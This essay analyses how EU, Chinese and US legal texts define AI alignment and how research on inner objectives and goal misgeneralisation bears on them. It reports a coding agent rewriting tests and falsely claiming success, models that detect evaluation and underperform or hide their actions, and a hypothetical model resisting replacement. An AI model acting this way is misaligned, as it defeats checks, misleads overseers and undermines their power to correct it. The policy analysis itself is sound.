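The safety and security chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists ten propensities that could be sources of systemic risk. The first is "misalignment with human intent" and the second is "misalignment with human values (e.g. disregard for fundamental rights)". The drafters, several of them AI researchers, brought back the word "values", which had dropped out before Bletchley.

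They also tied alignment less closely to control. The Declaration and the recital mention alignment only as part of a problem of control. The Code treats misalignment as a possible source of any systemic risk, and loss of control as a separate risk to which misalignment may contribute. Under this broader wording, a model that systematically disregards privacy could count as misaligned even if its operators could switch it off at any moment.

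The reference to fundamental rights makes "human values" much easier to apply. Europeans disagree about values, but an evaluator can at least look up what the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects and how courts have interpreted it. However, values cover more than rights. A model that mocks a grieving user goes against what most people value, though it is doubtful that it infringes a right. The "e.g." means that "human values" can include such cases, but the text gives no way to decide them.

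Several other items on the list, including discriminatory bias, also belong to social judiciousness. The seventh item is "lawlessness", which the drafters define as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that similarly situated persons would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. This adds the law as a third target alongside intent and values. The law is the easiest of the three to defend, because a government that applies it doesn't have to choose between competing moral views.

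The Code's glossary does not define alignment, intent or values. Measure 7.1 gives the best clue to whose intent counts. It covers the report that a signatory sends to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. The report must specify how the signatory intends the model to operate, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank different principles and instructions, and which topics it should refuse. The report must also include the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user begins.

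In practice, then, "human intent" probably means the provider's intent, and the user's intent counts as far as the provider has decided it should. This is an inference, because the drafters did not link the specification to the list of propensities. If it is right, it also shows why the separate entry for values is useful. A company could write a very permissive specification, under which the model does whatever any user asks, and the model would be perfectly aligned with the company's intent, but the company couldn't set aside fundamental rights by changing its specification.

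Other official documents combine the two targets. A briefing by the House of Lords Library, which does research for the upper house of the UK Parliament, defines misalignment as behaviour that conflicts with "human intentions or values". Read literally, this definition makes a model misaligned whatever it does when someone's intentions conflict with human values, because conflict with either is enough.

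### Three cases

The table applies the wording to three cases. The column on intent assumes that the provider's specification decides the matter.

| Case | Declaration and recital 110 | Code: human intent | Code: human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model obeys a malicious user | Intentional misuse | Misaligned if the specification forbids such help | Misaligned if fundamental rights suffer |
| A model refuses a lawful order on moral grounds | Possibly an issue of control | Depends on the specification | Probably not misaligned |
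| A coding agent rewrites its tests | Possibly an issue of control | Probably misaligned | No clear breach |

If a man asks a model to work out the home address and daily routine of a journalist he wants to frighten, and the model does so, it has done exactly what its user intended. "Human intent" alone is therefore a poor target for a safety rule. The Bletchley wording avoids this problem by treating the case as misuse. Under the Code, the help probably violates the provider's specification and certainly disregards the journalist's privacy. It may also show a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", the third propensity on the list. Because several entries could apply, it makes little difference whose intent counts.

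Whether a refusal counts as misalignment with human intent can depend on whose intent is meant. A landlord asks a model to draft an eviction notice that is lawful where she lives, and the model declines on the grounds that winter evictions are cruel. It has gone against the user's intent for the sake of a value. If the provider listed evictions among the topics to refuse, the model did as the provider wished, and the Code gives training a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a safety mitigation. If the provider wanted the model to help with any lawful request, the same refusal is a sign of misalignment with human intent. The status of the refusal therefore depends on a document that the company wrote. The drafters did not rank intent and values themselves. They asked each signatory to explain how its model ranks principles and instructions, which leaves the moral question of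 which should come first to the companies.

The third case is the coding agent that was told to make failing tests pass and replaced the expected results in the test file. Its user got what he literally asked for but surely wanted a working program. "Intent" ordinarily includes an instruction's purpose, so the agent was misaligned with the user's intent even though he had not forbidden it to edit the tests. It also failed at task reliability. Nothing in the case points to a harmful social trend. One altered file is weak evidence about a model's goals, though a researcher worried about AI takeover might see it as an early sign of a dangerous habit.

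The Bletchley phrase fits this case only in part. The result was unintended and involved human intent, but the user could have restored the file in a minute, so calling it an issue of control is a stretch. Under the Code, an evaluator could classify the failure as either "misalignment with human intent" or "lack of performance reliability". The choice affects the remedy, because an agent that can't repair the program needs more ability, while one that could have repaired it but took a shortcut needs different training. The agent's false report of success may also count as deception, which the Code defines separately.

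The edited file doesn't trigger a duty by itself, whatever the label. The Code's safety chapter covers models, and an agent is a system built on a model. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in designating it as a model with systemic risk. The provider of a designated model would have to consider whether a general tendency to defeat tests could contribute to a large-scale risk.

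### Whether the broad word helps developers or negotiators

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that polysemy, where one word has several related meanings, benefits those who build AI systems. It coins the word "glosslighting" for using a technical term to evoke its familiar meaning while being able to fall back on the technical one when someone objects.

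"Alignment" is one of LaCroix and colleagues' examples. Policymakers and the public take it as a promise of moral harmony between AI and human values, while engineers usually work with narrow substitutes, such as a model of which answers people prefer. LaCroix and colleagues argue that this gap lets developers "gesture toward ethical assurance" while committing themselves only to particular, often brittle techniques. They add that an earlier generation of programmers would have called much of what is now "misalignment" a bug. By "strategic" they mean that the effects are foreseeable and that institutions reward them, whatever the speaker believes, and they do not accuse anyone of lying.

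Their argument about alignment is a short part of a survey of many terms, and they don't document a developer using the word to escape a commitment. But this could happen under Annex XI. A provider can honestly report its "alignment" measures by describing a training procedure, and an inexperienced official may take the report as evidence that the model respects human values. The Code's specification makes this less likely, because once a company has written down its model's principles, the AI Office can compare them with what the model does.

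The argument is weaker as an account of how the word entered these texts. Governments, not developers, issued the Bletchley Declaration, and the EU's legislators copied from it. Companies may have benefited from the vague wording, but this does not show that they caused it.

A different explanation is that parties with different concerns can agree on a text if its wording is broad. A government worried mainly about discrimination and one worried mainly about runaway systems could both sign a statement about "human intent". Some of the people most concerned about extreme risks seem to have accepted this compromise. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter noticed that the governments had not mentioned an AI takeover, but still gave the wording "maybe B+" and thought the number and importance of the signatories very good. In *Comment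 on the Bletchley Declaration*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, one expert warned that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined" but also considered it important that the governments had highlighted human rights, fairness and privacy.

LaCroix and colleagues allow for this reply. They accept that strategic polysemy can be harmless, and in a footnote they distinguish it from the "empty signifier" of political theory, a word whose meaning is so open that it can unite people with quite different demands. "Human intent" at Bletchley looks more like an empty signifier than like glosslighting, because it had no narrow technical definition that anyone could retreat to.

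This argument is convincing as a defence of the Declaration, though without a record of the negotiations nobody can be sure that the governments needed the vagueness. It is much weaker as a defence of a legal duty, because the governments agreed on a word without agreeing on a test for it. The signatories recognised that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", and so postponed the disagreement. The Code's drafters settled part of it by referring to fundamental rights, and the providers settle much of the rest when they write their specifications.

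### Whether the Act gives alignment audits a basis

Jha and colleagues argue that the AI Act gives no principled basis for telling a bias audit from a self-replication audit. In support, they quote the Act's phrase "alignment with human intent" and its wording on evaluating models with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies".

Neither passage requires an audit of alignment. The alignment phrase is in a recital. The phrase about tools also appears in Article 51, where, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains, it is used to help decide whether a model has "high impact capabilities" and so falls under the stricter rules. That test concerns what the model can do, so a sufficiently capable model falls under those rules however well aligned it is.

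Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources". The tests therefore target systemic risk. Recital 110 lists self-replication and discriminatory bias as separate examples of that risk, and testing for one is a different task from testing for the other.

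The Act doesn't specify which method suits which job, or which an evaluator should do first if time is short. The criticism is correct in this narrower form, and the Code addresses it only in part. The Code requires tests that are "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk" and lists examples, from sets of questions to red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses, but it doesn't match the methods to the risks.

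The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, so a signatory has to analyse it in full only if its own review identifies it as a systemic risk. Self-replication appears in the Code as a possible cause of loss of control. The Code thus gives checking for self-replication priority over checking for bias, and someone whose main concern is social judiciousness could reasonably object.

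Jha and colleagues do not mention a bigger gap, which is that the Code's provisions on evaluations and acceptable risk levels do not expressly require a signatory to measure how far its model is aligned with anyone's intent or values. Evaluations must assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" appears to let a signatory leave propensities out. A signatory must use capabilities to define the levels at which it judges a risk acceptable, and "may additionally incorporate" propensities. Assessing loss of control without looking at a model's tendencies would still be difficult, and the AI Office might well reject the attempt.

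If the AI Office wanted such a measurement, it could start from the Code's distinction between intent and values. An auditor could test for misalignment with intent by comparing the model's behaviour with the provider's own specification, and for misalignment with values by looking for outputs that disregard the rights in the Charter. The auditor would need to report the two results separately because behaviour that improves a model's result on one test can worsen its result on the other, as the example of the landlord's eviction notice shows.

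## Alignment as conformity with state or political values in China and the United States

The European Code of Practice leaves companies to decide much of what "human values" means. China's rules on chatbots and other generative AI specify the state's own values. In the United States, the federal government has set political conditions on the AI models it buys. Neither country's binding rules depend on the word "alignment", though journalists and researchers often use it to describe them.

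### Adherence in the Chinese measures

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires services to "adhere to the core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. The same clause forbids inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Zou and Zhang say the measures particularly target the risks of information content.

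English-language coverage soon used the researchers' word "aligned". McKay, in *China Issues Rules for Generative AI, Mandating Adherence to 'Socialist Values'*, described the aim as healthy content "aligned with" those values. The verb in the Chinese clause is 坚持 (*jianchi*), to uphold or adhere to, rather than 对齐 (*duiqi*), literally to line things up, which is Chinese researchers' term for alignment.

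The clause also applies to "the provision and use" of services, so it regulates what companies and their users do, regardless of the model's goals. A company could probably comply by putting a reliable filter in front of a model that was never trained to follow the rules. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research.

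### The test questions and pass marks

A later national standard adds numerical requirements to these prohibitions. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it. It is meant mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their filing and registration with the authorities. CSET, which translated the standard, questions how far officials can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing so hard.

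The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist core values, including harm to the "national image" and the promotion of terrorism or obscenity. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive uses such as medicine. An appendix sets out how to test for them.

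| What the assessor tests | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% of answers free of them in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
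| Training data | Not applicable | 4,000 items of each type by hand and 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |

Under the third row, a company can't pass by training its model to decline anything political. The questions the model should answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so it has to discuss these subjects and do so acceptably.

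The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks combined, and the minimum numbers of questions give some risks more weight. A company must write at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks concerning socialist values and discrimination, but only 20 on each of the others. If its bank has exactly 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 140 on other people's rights, a model that answered all 140 unacceptably and the rest acceptably would score about 93% and pass. The refusal test might not catch this model either, because its questions have to cover only those 17 risks.

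TC260, the committee that administers the new standard, also issued its 2024 predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET's introduction to that document distinguishes between listed risks that are recognised internationally, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, and those specific to China's censored internet, such as answers about the country's political system. The test therefore covers more than censorship, but it is still a test of content. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted that the country's first national AI security standards concentrate on current harms rather than emerging risks from the most advanced systems.

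Companies must take technical measures to make answers respond better to "the intent of users' input" and to bring them closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". This requirement is close to what many engineers mean by alignment, but it has no pass mark of its own.

### Where Chinese documents use the word

The word 对齐 appears in guidance from TC260, the standards committee under China's internet regulator. The committee published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and the second a year later. According to China Daily, an addendum to Framework 2.0 on trustworthy AI calls for both ultimate human control and value alignment. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes the addendum's call for humans to "retain the final decision-making authority" and notes its proposal of circuit breakers for extreme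 situations. The addendum thus treats control and value alignment as separate principles, whereas the Bletchley Declaration used alignment to explain a problem of control.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, uses two alignment terms. The first is 安全对齐 (safety alignment). According to the framework, a model that gets too little of it in training cannot effectively internalise safety rules. The second is 价值观对齐 (value alignment), which appears in an item on unsuitable training data. According to that item, false or biased data can affect a model's value alignment and make its output less accurate, less credible or even illegal.

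A different item covers models that break rules to finish a task, take permissions they weren't given, deceive their testers or refuse a user's instructions. Many alignment researchers would consider these behaviours central to their field. TC260 calls them "behaviour deviating from expectations" and doesn't use 对齐, the Chinese word for alignment, there. In these passages, 对齐 instead refers to training models to produce safe and acceptable output.

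TC260 doesn't specify whose values it means by "value alignment." In Chinese academic writing, the phrase usually refers to the values of humanity as a whole. *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*, Sun and Wang's paper on how AI might reshape human values, describes value alignment as using technical means to keep AI consistent with humanity's values. A company preparing for registration would probably read TC260's framework more narrowly, because its example of failure is illegal output, and Chinese law defines what is illegal.

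The frameworks are not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use Framework 3.0 as a benchmark to hold companies to. Such guidance can also lead quickly to formal standards. TC260 drafted a plan of standards four months after the first framework, according to Sheehan and Singer, and those on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer still found that control of politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they expected it to remain so. Developers in China therefore have binding duties about what their models may say but, so far, mostly non-binding guidance on keeping the models under control.

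### Neutrality as a condition of sale

President Donald Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued on 23 July 2025, sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Neither principle contains the word "alignment". The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The ideological neutrality principle requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

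The neutrality principle forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them. This exception is large, because a company may be able to comply by disclosing its system prompt, specification or evaluations. The ban does not clearly cover unintended slant from training data, although a false answer could still breach the truth-seeking principle.

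The Office of Management and Budget issued the procurement guidance in December 2025. At a minimum, agencies must obtain from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a card documenting the model, the system or its data;
- materials to help users;
- a way for users to report bad output.

An agency that wants more information can ask about training, evaluations and the controls a customer can set. The guidance has no equivalent of China's question bank or its 90% pass mark. The order requires contracts to make the vendor pay for removing its model if the agency terminates the contract over a breach the vendor has failed to fix.

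Both governments object to political content in AI output, but their rules differ considerably in legal effect. A company that ignores the American order loses federal customers but can still sell the same model to everyone else, while the Chinese measures apply to any service offered to the public. Under the American order, disclosure can excuse a slanted model. Nothing in the Chinese standard suggests that a company could excuse an answer inciting subversion by warning users about it.

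The order, however, is less neutral than its second principle. DEI is the only ideology it names, so vendors can tell much more easily what counts as a forbidden slant toward DEI than toward any other ideology. A company that trains one model for all its customers may also decide it is safest to change the model for everyone, which would extend the order's influence well beyond procurement.

### Alignment with a commander

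*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025), a proposal about weapons and other military systems, is the American text that does use "alignment" for a government's purposes. It builds on the Pentagon's Technology Readiness Levels, which rate a technology from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in operation). An AI system can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, so Browne and Bailey propose five more criteria, the first of which is alignment. Browne works for the US Air Force and Bailey for National Intelligence University, but the proposal is their own and not Defense Department policy.

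Alignment here is the degree to which a system's "objectives, behavior, and outputs" fit the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that human commanders set. One example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area until it finds a target. It must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires and must not "creatively" look for targets outside its authorisation. Testers would put the system through many scenarios and fail it if it ever took a forbidden action, which is a much stricter standard than a 90% pass mark, as it should be for a weapon.

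This definition is clearer than the European texts about whose intent counts, but it doesn't say clearly what happens when a commander's goals conflict with the ethical constraints. Browne and Bailey write of "lawful orders", which suggests that the law comes first, but a commander who sets both the goals and the constraints could relax the constraints. They also expect that an intelligence tool aligned with its commanders' priorities will not skew or omit information because of biased training data. However, the priorities themselves could skew the results. If a commander is convinced that an attack is coming, a tool aligned with that commander's priorities might overstate the evidence for one.

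### A different target or a different meaning

Someone could defend all these uses by pointing out that alignment research never settled whose values count. The definition that Bengio and colleagues give, for example, allows the values to come from a government that claims to speak for its society, or from an army. A private company that writes its own specification has no obviously better claim to choose the values than a state does.

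This is correct as a point about language. Objecting to socialist values as a target is a political objection, and calling the target a misuse of the word "alignment" only hides the disagreement. But a target can fit the technical definition and still be one that nobody should accept. Whether it is legitimate in that stronger sense depends on questions the definition cannot settle, including who chose the values, by what process, and whether the people affected can challenge the choice.

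The choice of target changes the meaning of alignment when a drafter writes "human values" and an official applies the state's values. Suppose a student asks a chatbot about a protest that the authorities censor, and the chatbot answers accurately. Most accounts of human values include honesty and would count this as a good answer, but an assessor using the Chinese standard might mark it as harmful to the national image. The measures avoid this problem by openly naming socialist values, while TC260 leaves it open by using "value alignment" without explaining the term.

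Another objection is that a test of a model's answers gives only indirect evidence of what the model is trying to do, which is what researchers who worry about an AI takeover want to know. One model may score 95% because it has absorbed the rules, and another because it recognises test questions and follows the rules only during the test. The Chinese pass mark does apply to a model's raw output, before any filter, so it at least measures the model itself. But there is good reason not to rely on the test too much. TC260, the committee in charge of it, describes models that notice they are being evaluated and then lower their performance or disguise what they have done to get a better result.

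Output tests can reveal a good deal about a model's objectives when the outputs expose them, so the objection that they reveal nothing is exaggerated. It is also unfair to the Chinese standard and the American order, which set out to regulate model outputs. The objection is more damaging to Browne and Bailey, who include objectives in their definition but assess them through scenario tests, checklists and compliance with directives. They expect future software to scan a system's logs for signs that it has departed from its objective, but for now a commander would know only how the weapon behaved in the scenarios tested.

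Whether the coding agent that rewrote its tests counts as misaligned depends on what is being aligned. None of the 31 Chinese risks clearly covers altering a test file, so a model that does this could still get full marks. Framework 3.0 might cover it as behaviour that deviates from expectations, but the framework is only guidance. Under the American order, the false report of success might count against truthfulness, but the edit itself would not matter. Only Browne and Bailey would clearly call the agent misaligned, because it interpreted its task in a way its user did not intend.

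## Inner and outer objectives, and the legal definition of an AI system

Whether a government wants AI aligned with human intent, socialist values or a commander's orders, developers have to train a model to pursue that target. Training responds only to the reward, so a model can score well without pursuing what its developers intended. Researchers have separate terms for the goal that developers set and the goal that a model learns. None of the main AI laws uses those terms, but the distinction matters to lawyers because the leading legal definitions of AI refer to a system's "objectives" without making clear which kind they mean.

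### The goal developers set and the goal a model learns

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The "base objective", or outer objective, is the standard, such as a reward, by which training selects one possible model over another. The trained model may itself be an optimiser, meaning it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", and its objective is the inner objective. Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the outer objective, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the outer objective and the inner one.

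In the paper's example, an agent learns to solve mazes in which every door is red, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Throughout training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might go to the doors or to the red objects, because nothing in its training favoured one over the other.

A model need not have an inner objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the inner objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from what a system does. An inspector can observe behaviour, but must examine a network's internal workings to find out whether it searches for ways to achieve a goal.

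### The coin experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, the agent was good at the game. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. It generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently.

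This is goal misgeneralisation. The agent kept its skill in a new setting but appeared to pursue a different goal. The reward was correctly specified, since it was given only for collecting coins. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a badly specified reward by how well the model scores on its reward. A model with a badly specified reward does something nobody wanted but scores well, as in reward hacking, while a model whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly. If the researchers had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end, the same run past the coin would have earned the full reward, and the mistake would have been in how they specified it.

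Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. But the researchers knew which two features they had tied together, whereas a developer who trains a model on a large part of the internet has no list of all the features that happen to occur together there.

A test score can hide the problem. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, which sounds like partial success. But a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because it often ran into the coin on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and holes. Armstrong and colleagues had an interest in making the standard agent look bad, because they were promoting their own company's method, which scored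 71.70% after a single bit of human feedback. Still, the comparison with the crude program is simple and hard to dismiss.

The agent's goal is also harder to identify than it seems. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, which suggests that its goal was "move right" rather than "go to the wall". Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to being at the wall. Two parts of one small agent had learned different substitutes for the coin, so a law that refers to the goals a system pursues may assume that those goals are more unified than they are.

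Langosco and colleagues add that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. They showed that the agent's behavioural objective was wrong, not that the agent was searching for ways to achieve it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also define the problem without requiring an internal representation of a goal, but they do require that the model could carry out the intended task in the new setting. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they gave it a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following while its score fell further below zero. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck, and they counted this as a failure of capability.

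They found the same pattern in a language model, Gopher, without any further training. They showed it ten examples of arithmetic in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values before answering. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?"

### Whether current models have stable goals

These agents are small or old, and more recent writers disagree about how much they prove. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers, presents goal misgeneralisation as a way people could lose control of an AI system even if they specified their goals perfectly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains why sceptics are unconvinced that misaligned goals would lead to catastrophe. One of its examples is another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent was rewarded only for opening chests and trained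 with more chests than keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, including ones it could never use.

That agent had picked up an unintended goal alongside the intended one, which is far from wanting to disempower anybody. The argument requires a much stronger form of misalignment. For instance, an AI system might value some goal so highly that the amount it could realistically achieve would, in its view, outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. Collecting surplus keys is not evidence of such a goal, which is a good objection to the inference, though it doesn't show that a more capable system couldn't acquire one.

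*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study that surveyed 272 experts in rounds, found disagreement about whether AI has goals at all. One participant attributed harm to "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Another was willing to say a system was "pursuing a goal" whenever it acted outside human intentions and could cause harm, however the goal had formed. On the second view, an agent that sets itself a subtask while moving a company's database to a new language would count. The two participants could agree about everything that agent did and still disagree about whether it had a goal.

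In the tests by Sehwag and colleagues, the model's behaviour depended heavily on how a tool was named, which is a reason to doubt that such goals are stable. The model could still have had a fixed goal and misjudged the renamed tool. It is well established that models have tendencies their developers did not intend, but much less clear that a given model has one goal that stays the same across settings.

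### How the International AI Safety Report puts it to policymakers

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation in one sentence each. It accurately defines goal misspecification as a mismatch between the objective given to an AI system and the developer's intention. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system correctly follows an objective in training but "applies it in unintended ways" in a different environment.

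This suggests that the system learned the right objective and then misapplied it, whereas the coin agent had apparently learned the wrong one from the start. The glossary also drops the requirement of competence, which widens the meaning slightly. The agent that got stuck when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down arguably fits the glossary's wording, although they expressly excluded it. Bengio's paper of the following month is about as brief but more precise, so a lack of space doesn't explain the change. In Bengio's definition, the AI system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour during training and safety testing but different behaviour once the system is in use. The mention of safety testing is particularly useful to a regulator because it makes clear that a model can pass the tests and still have learned the wrong goal.

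The 2026 edition uses the coin example, but Bengio and colleagues say the agent heads for the coin's "original location". The agent that ran through the wall did not stop there. Their description fits a different experiment in the same paper, in which the agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze and kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. The error does not change the lesson for policymakers.

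The 2026 edition describes misaligned systems as having "goals that conflict with the intentions" of developers, users or society, in a passage that ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quoted to its readers. Elsewhere the edition treats misalignment as a propensity to behave against such intentions. A chatbot that regularly invents court cases has this propensity, but it need not have a goal of misleading people. Someone who remembers only the passage about goals might conclude that a regulator must first prove that a model has goals, which some experts in the Delphi study dispute.

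### Where the laws leave the distinction out

SB 53, the EU's AI Act and the Code of Practice do not distinguish a badly specified reward from a misgeneralised goal. The definitions in AGORA's archive copy of SB 53, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), concern what a model does, such as evading its developer's control, and the harm that results. The Code lists "misalignment with human intent" as one propensity, regardless of its cause.

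This is sensible for a duty to report incidents, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Better rewards would not have helped the coin agent, which needed more varied levels. SB 53 and the Code leave developers to work out the remedy, so the omission does little damage as long as they look for the cause.

The closest clause is in S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal. The clause covers a system that pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend, which appears to include both causes. But it applies only to AI systems, and the bill's definition of AI makes that coverage less certain.

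### From "human-defined" to "explicit or implicit" objectives

Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook of legal definitions of AI, traces almost all of them to four lineages. The chapter of the U.S. Code on the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), at 15 U.S.C. 9401, defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Congress enacted this definition on 1 January 2021, in nearly the same words that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was then using.

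In 2023, the OECD revised its own definition, replacing "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit objectives" to reflect what it called the scientific consensus. Developers may program an objective directly, but an objective can also be implicit in rules that people write, or a system may be able to learn new objectives. The OECD's example was ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback on its answers.

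The OECD's later memorandum, which the OECD's *What is AI?* summarises, describes four overlapping kinds of objective:

- explicit and human-defined, as when a developer encodes a reward;
- implicit in rules, as when a car stops at red lights without any stated aim of avoiding accidents;
- implicit in training data, in which case the engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit";
- not fully known in advance, as when a recommender system gradually learns a user's preferences.

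An engineer who doesn't know which objectives are in the data is in much the same position as the researchers were before they moved the coin. The OECD removed a phrase that was hard to reconcile with the distinction between inner and outer objectives, though it did not adopt the distinction itself.

The EU's legislators adopted the new wording in Article 3(1) of the AI Act. Recital 12 adds that a system's objectives may differ from its "intended purpose" in a given context. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) illustrate the difference with a company's virtual assistant. Its objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, and its intended purpose is to help a particular department with certain tasks. The two differ even when everything is working well, so the recital almost certainly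 isn't describing misalignment, although it sounds as if it is. The guidelines also call objectives "internal to the system". Here, "internal" refers to the goals of the system's tasks, as opposed to the setting in which people use it.

The guidelines come closer to the research when they explain the word "implicit". Explicit objectives are goals that a developer encodes, for example as a cumulative reward. Implicit objectives are goals that someone could deduce from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and they may arise from training data. The coin agent's explicit objective is to get the coin, and its implicit objective is to move right. These are almost exactly what Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective and the behavioural objective. But the legislators joined "explicit" and "implicit" with "or", so a system with either kind of objective can qualify as AI, whether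 or not the two match.

| Text | Wording | Does it cover objectives a model picks up in training? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 U.S.C. 9401 (2021) | "human-defined objectives" | Unclear |
| OECD definition (2023) | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Yes, by the OECD's own explanation |
| EU AI Act (2024) | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Yes, according to the Commission's guidelines |
| SB 53 (2025) | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Probably |
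| S. 2938 (bill, 2025) | "human-defined objectives" | Disputable |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, 2026) | Refers to 15 U.S.C. 9401 | Unclear |

### Can S. 2938 cover goals that no human defined?

Suppose a company trains a very large model to keep its computers running. Throughout training, the model could do this only if it kept running itself, and it comes to pursue its own continued operation, even when staff try to replace it. No human defined that objective, so if the definition in S. 2938 refers to the objective a model actually pursues, this model is not AI under the bill. It then can't be an AI system in a loss-of-control scenario, and the bill would miss one of the cases for which its sponsors wrote the clause on unintended goals.

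The government would reply that "human-defined objectives" are the ones people give the technology, which is the outer objective. The company chose the reward, so the model is AI whatever it learned. The rest of the bill supports this argument. It defines AI as technology that "enables" software to make decisions for human objectives, and a technology can do this even if one product built with it goes wrong. An AI system need only be a model, program or tool "within the field of artificial intelligence", which is a loose test. Scheming includes an AI system hiding its "true capabilities and objectives", an odd phrase if its objectives are by definition the ones people gave it. Courts also try not to read one clause in a way that leaves another without effect.

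The developer's best answer is that the clause on unintended goals would still cover some cases, because a person can define an objective without intending it. A researcher who rewards the coin agent for reaching the right-hand end has done this. On this reading, S. 2938 covers badly specified rewards but not misgeneralised goals, and the two definitions are consistent. The developer could add that the OECD had dropped "human-defined" two years before the senators introduced their bill, so Congress would have chosen the narrower phrase when a broader one was available. With fines of at least $1 million a day, a court might also hesitate to resolve a real doubt against the company.

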